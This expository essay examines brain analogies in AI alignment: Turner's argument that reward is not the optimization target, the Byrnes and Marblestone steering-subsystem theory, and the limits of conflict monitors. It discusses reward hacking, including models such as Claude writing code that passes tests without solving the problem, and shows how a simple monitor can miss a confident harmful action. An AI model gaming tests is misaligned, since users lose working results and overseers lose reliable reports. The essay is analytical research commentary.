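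A stronger version of the argument concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Developers mostly train human values into a model late, after it has learned to predict text, whereas emotional signals in the brain shape a plan while it is forming. The argument is that values added late should therefore be fragile, just as judgement fails in Damasio's patients. But those patients had lost a connection that was already working, so their injuries are not evidence about one that forms late. Researchers could test the claim directly by training the same values into models at different stages.

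Even an exact copy of the ACC's supposed conflict monitor could give false reassurance about an AI agent. In the 2001 model, the conflict between two responses is the product of their activations. Suppose an agent is about to delete a user's files. If "delete" has an activation of 0.6 and "ask first" has 0.5, the conflict is 0.30, and a monitor could stop the agent. If "delete" has 0.95 and "ask first" has 0.02, the conflict is only 0.019. The monitor would miss this more dangerous case, along with others in which an agent pursues the wrong goal and no alternative response is strongly active.

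### Whether models pursue reward

People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing reward to dopamine. The brain gets dopamine for food and the model gets reward for a good answer, so, by this analogy, a capable model will come to want reward and look for ways to get more of it. In the extreme case, it would take control of whatever delivers the reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

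Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. When someone eats a pizza, the brain's reward makes thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" more likely to guide behaviour in future. It doesn't automatically create the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry". Turner suggests the term "cognition-updater" to avoid the misleading associations of the word "reward".

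Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button changes how it thinks. On Turner's account, the robot has no particular reason to press the button, because the training strengthened thoughts about rubbish. A robot that cares about rubbish might even avoid pressing the button, since that could change what it cares about.

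The usual reply is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training also rewards reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but that isn't what they mainly want.

An invented example shows where this argument is strong and where it is weaker. Suppose a model tries to write working code on 99% of programming problems, and on the other 1% works out what the checking program will accept. If both approaches pass 80% of the time, they have the same average advantage, which is zero, and training favours neither. Now suppose that some checks are faulty, so the second approach passes 90% of the time. The overall pass rate is

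0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.801.

The second approach now has an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.801 = 0.099 before dividing by the standard deviation, so training will tend to make it more common. Much therefore depends on how good the checks are and whether the model's reasoning ever involves the checker. That probably won't happen in a model trained from scratch, but a language model's pretraining text includes plenty about tests, rewards and cheating. Turner acknowledged that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the essay had not analysed.

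Turner's argument also doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question another reader posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is most convincing for systems that plan ahead, because they are designed to choose actions by comparing the rewards they predict. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly without a model of what actions lead to. GRPO is also of this type, but the problem of pretraining remains.

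Some language models, including Claude models, have written code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Some critics think this refutes the essay by Turner, who posts as TurnTrout. Turner later replied that the essay was about whether the reward signal itself becomes the trained model's target. Reward hacking doesn't settle that, because a model may have learned to make tests pass without aiming for the reward that followed during training.

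Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. To test whether a model fits this definition, researchers could give it convincing evidence that the scoring is reversed in this session, so that code that fails the tests earns the reward. The model would have to discover this evidence itself, since it might take a direct statement as an instruction. A model optimizing for passing tests would still pass them, while a reward optimizer would fail them on purpose. Both kinds of model are a problem for a user who wants working code.

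The comparison with dopamine doesn't decide the matter, because dopamine also seems to work as a teaching signal. Dopamine neurons hardly respond to juice that a thirsty monkey fully expects, yet the monkey still wants it. Human behaviour is mixed evidence too. Most people don't try to get as much cocaine as possible, but Turner concedes that some people strongly value reward itself, and that most would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza, without the pizza, over a pizza that gave them no pleasure.

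People also keep learning from reward while they act. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a model with a training cut-off stops learning from reward at the cut-off, and after release it only acts. If it had learned to value reward, it would then be pursuing something it no longer receives. It might still behave as it did in training, so the cut-off doesn't make it safe.

Even if the dopamine argument is rejected, Turner still expects a trained system to pursue something that went along with reward during training, and that could also be harmful. The name of a signal can also reassure people too much. Someone who reads that a model has "dopamine neurons" that dip after a mistake might assume that the model learns from its mistakes. Xu and colleagues, who chose the name, showed only that the coordinates it refers to help predict changes in the model's chances of success.

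### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a much more detailed comparison, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine *Asterisk*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the striatum. It can do little at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly hard-wired and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

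This division makes it puzzling that people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, since evolution can't have wired the concept of a scientist into the brainstem. Byrnes suggests that the brain contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because innate circuits detect a little danger in a safe situation. An assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. As the child grows up, those patterns come to include more abstract kinds of mild danger, such as social awkwardness, and eventually a joke is enough to make them laugh.

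Some evidence supports parts of this account. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests many separate teaching signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory's details are far from validated.

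Marblestone argues that the steering subsystem is worth studying because AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. Evolution has produced many such signals, including some that make people care about one another. Understanding them might let researchers give an AI system kind motives instead of selfish ones.

For AI safety, the crucial assumption is that future AI will be built in this way. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of general intelligence, and developers to arrive at a design more like the brain's. Marblestone says plainly that if large language models turn out to be enough, the theory has little to say about AI safety. Language models have improved quickly, so this is a serious possibility. Present models differ from Byrnes's picture in several ways that bear on the conclusion:

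| | The brain, according to Byrnes | A typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| When learning happens | Throughout life | The weights stop changing after training |
| Where reward comes from | Mostly innate circuits inside the brain | Software or human ratings outside the network |
| How many training signals | Perhaps hundreds or thousands | A prediction loss, then often one number per answer |
| What the learner knows when rewards begin | Very little | Most of what it will ever know |

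The last difference may be the most important. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem influences which concepts a child forms, whereas a language model has already formed its concepts by the time developers start to reward it.

Other arguments that language models are like brains rely on similarity scores. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* argues that links between AI and the cortex support a view of commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". But this is a different sense of "brain-like", since a model that predicts activity in the brain's language regions may have nothing resembling a steering subsystem. The essay also reports that the match with the language network peaks fairly early in training, while the models' abilities continue to improve. So whatever produces the later abilities, which worry people most, doesn't increase the match.

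In *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, Berg (2021) argues more broadly for studying the brain because it is the best available example of a system with both general intelligence and human values. A full understanding of its algorithms would have to include how to build a system at least as well aligned as a typical person. Berg would therefore expect a superintelligent system built like a brain to be safer than one with an unfamiliar design.

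Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that people aren't always safe for other people. Steiner also suspected that people are trustworthy partly because they are limited, so a brain-like system with ten times the resources might not be trustworthy. Byrnes replied with the weaker claim that some people have roughly the motives we would want in an AI. He added that motives depend on both the brain's algorithms and life experience, and that developers would struggle to reproduce either exactly.

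The brain is also a problematic example of successful alignment because human brains would be expected to have human values. Giving a system the values its designer chose is harder. If evolution counts as the designer, the brain is an example of failure, which is how Turner uses it. Berg's example shows that a physical system can have human values, but not that developers could produce those values on purpose.

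A comment from Evan Hubinger, who supervised Berg's work, also helped narrow down what to study. He pointed out that a system trained to predict people will probably learn to work out what they think and feel, because that improves its predictions. Sharing their feelings doesn't improve predictions in the same way, so it may not develop without help. If so, knowing how the brain produces empathy could be useful even to people building systems quite unlike a brain.

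### Analogies as sources of hypotheses

Franklin followed his list of twelve properties with the words "Let the experiment be made." An analogy that suggests an experiment can be valuable even when it provides little evidence. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that scientists such as Kepler and Maxwell often thought in analogies. Dabney and colleagues borrowed an algorithm from AI, looked for signs of it in dopamine neurons, and found the pattern it predicted.

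Neuroscientists make a similar case in The Transmitter. People cope well with small changes to an image that can fool an AI system, and they are good at understanding what someone means by an ambiguous instruction. Finding out how the brain does these things might suggest ways to build safer systems. This argument requires only that the brain has solved these problems, not that present models resemble the brain.

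Analogies can also point to ways a system might fail. Berg starts with a person who dislikes Brussels sprouts but eats them because they want to be the kind of person who does. An AI system might likewise form preferences about its own preferences. In Berg's example, a chatbot values saying something mean at −75, being funny at 25, being truthful at 35 and being surprising at 10. A remark with all four qualities scores −5, so the chatbot doesn't make it. If the chatbot came to dislike always being nice, and valued breaking the habit at 6, the total would be 1 and it would make the remark.

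One commenter objected that the sprouts are a poor example, because a wish to please one's girlfriend could explain the behaviour without any preference about preferences. The objection doesn't undermine the hypothesis about AI, because researchers can look for such preferences in a model whether or not people have them.

An analogy can keep directing research after it has stopped being useful. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns that vibrating forks would produce, but quantum theory turned out to explain the light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a misleading analogy can become entrenched because researchers produce data that fit it. Someone who has decided that a model has an ACC may describe every signal of difficulty as conflict.

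Careful wording reduces this risk. In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system for AI agents that is partly based on conflict monitoring. The system stores the facts of an event separately from its emotional meaning, and a language model acting as the controller uses both to decide what to do. They call this controller "ACC-inspired only at the functional level" and explicitly disclaim any anatomical equivalence. Readers therefore know that they can't use evidence about the ACC to judge whether the system works.

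A separate experiment tested the main idea on three invented conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work. For each conflict, the researchers marked ten emotional memories as critical in advance. The full system first found 30 relevant memories, then kept the ten with the greatest emotional importance. On average, it retrieved 9.3 of the critical memories, compared with 5.0 for a version that selected memories only by how closely they matched the situation. This result is not very surprising, because the critical memories were probably also among the most emotional. With only three conflicts, the statistical test used to compare the two versions couldn't have reached significance.

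Five people then rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. The full system had the highest average, but the differences weren't significant. Although it is called "conflict-aware", it scored slightly lower on sensitivity to conflict than the version without the emotional ranking (0.11 against 0.14 standard deviations above the raters' averages). It also lacks a conflict monitor by the standard of the 2001 model, because no part of it calculates how strongly the possible responses compete.

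### Questions to ask about a brain analogy

- **What do the brain and the AI system share?** They may behave alike, compute the same quantity or have comparable parts. An argument that needs comparable parts can't rest on similar test scores.
- **How certain is the claim about the brain?** If it depends on what the ACC does, ask whether the argument would survive if a rival theory were right.
- **What connects the shared feature to the conclusion?** Damage or stimulation can show that a brain region causes an ability. Activity during a task can't.
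- **How often would the parallel appear without the mechanism?** If small networks with no monitor make the same errors as people, those errors are poor evidence of one.
- **Is a missing part really necessary?** An AI system may get the same result in another way, for example by writing out its reasoning.
- **Which differences affect the conclusion?** Neurons and transistors differ in countless ways that may not matter. Whether the system still receives rewards after release probably does.
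- **Which systems does the claim cover?** An argument about a future AI with a steering subsystem may not apply to today's language models, and a result for a bare network may not apply to an agent with tools.
- **What result would count against it?** Someone who says that a model pursues reward should be able to describe a choice that a reward-seeking model would make and another model would not.
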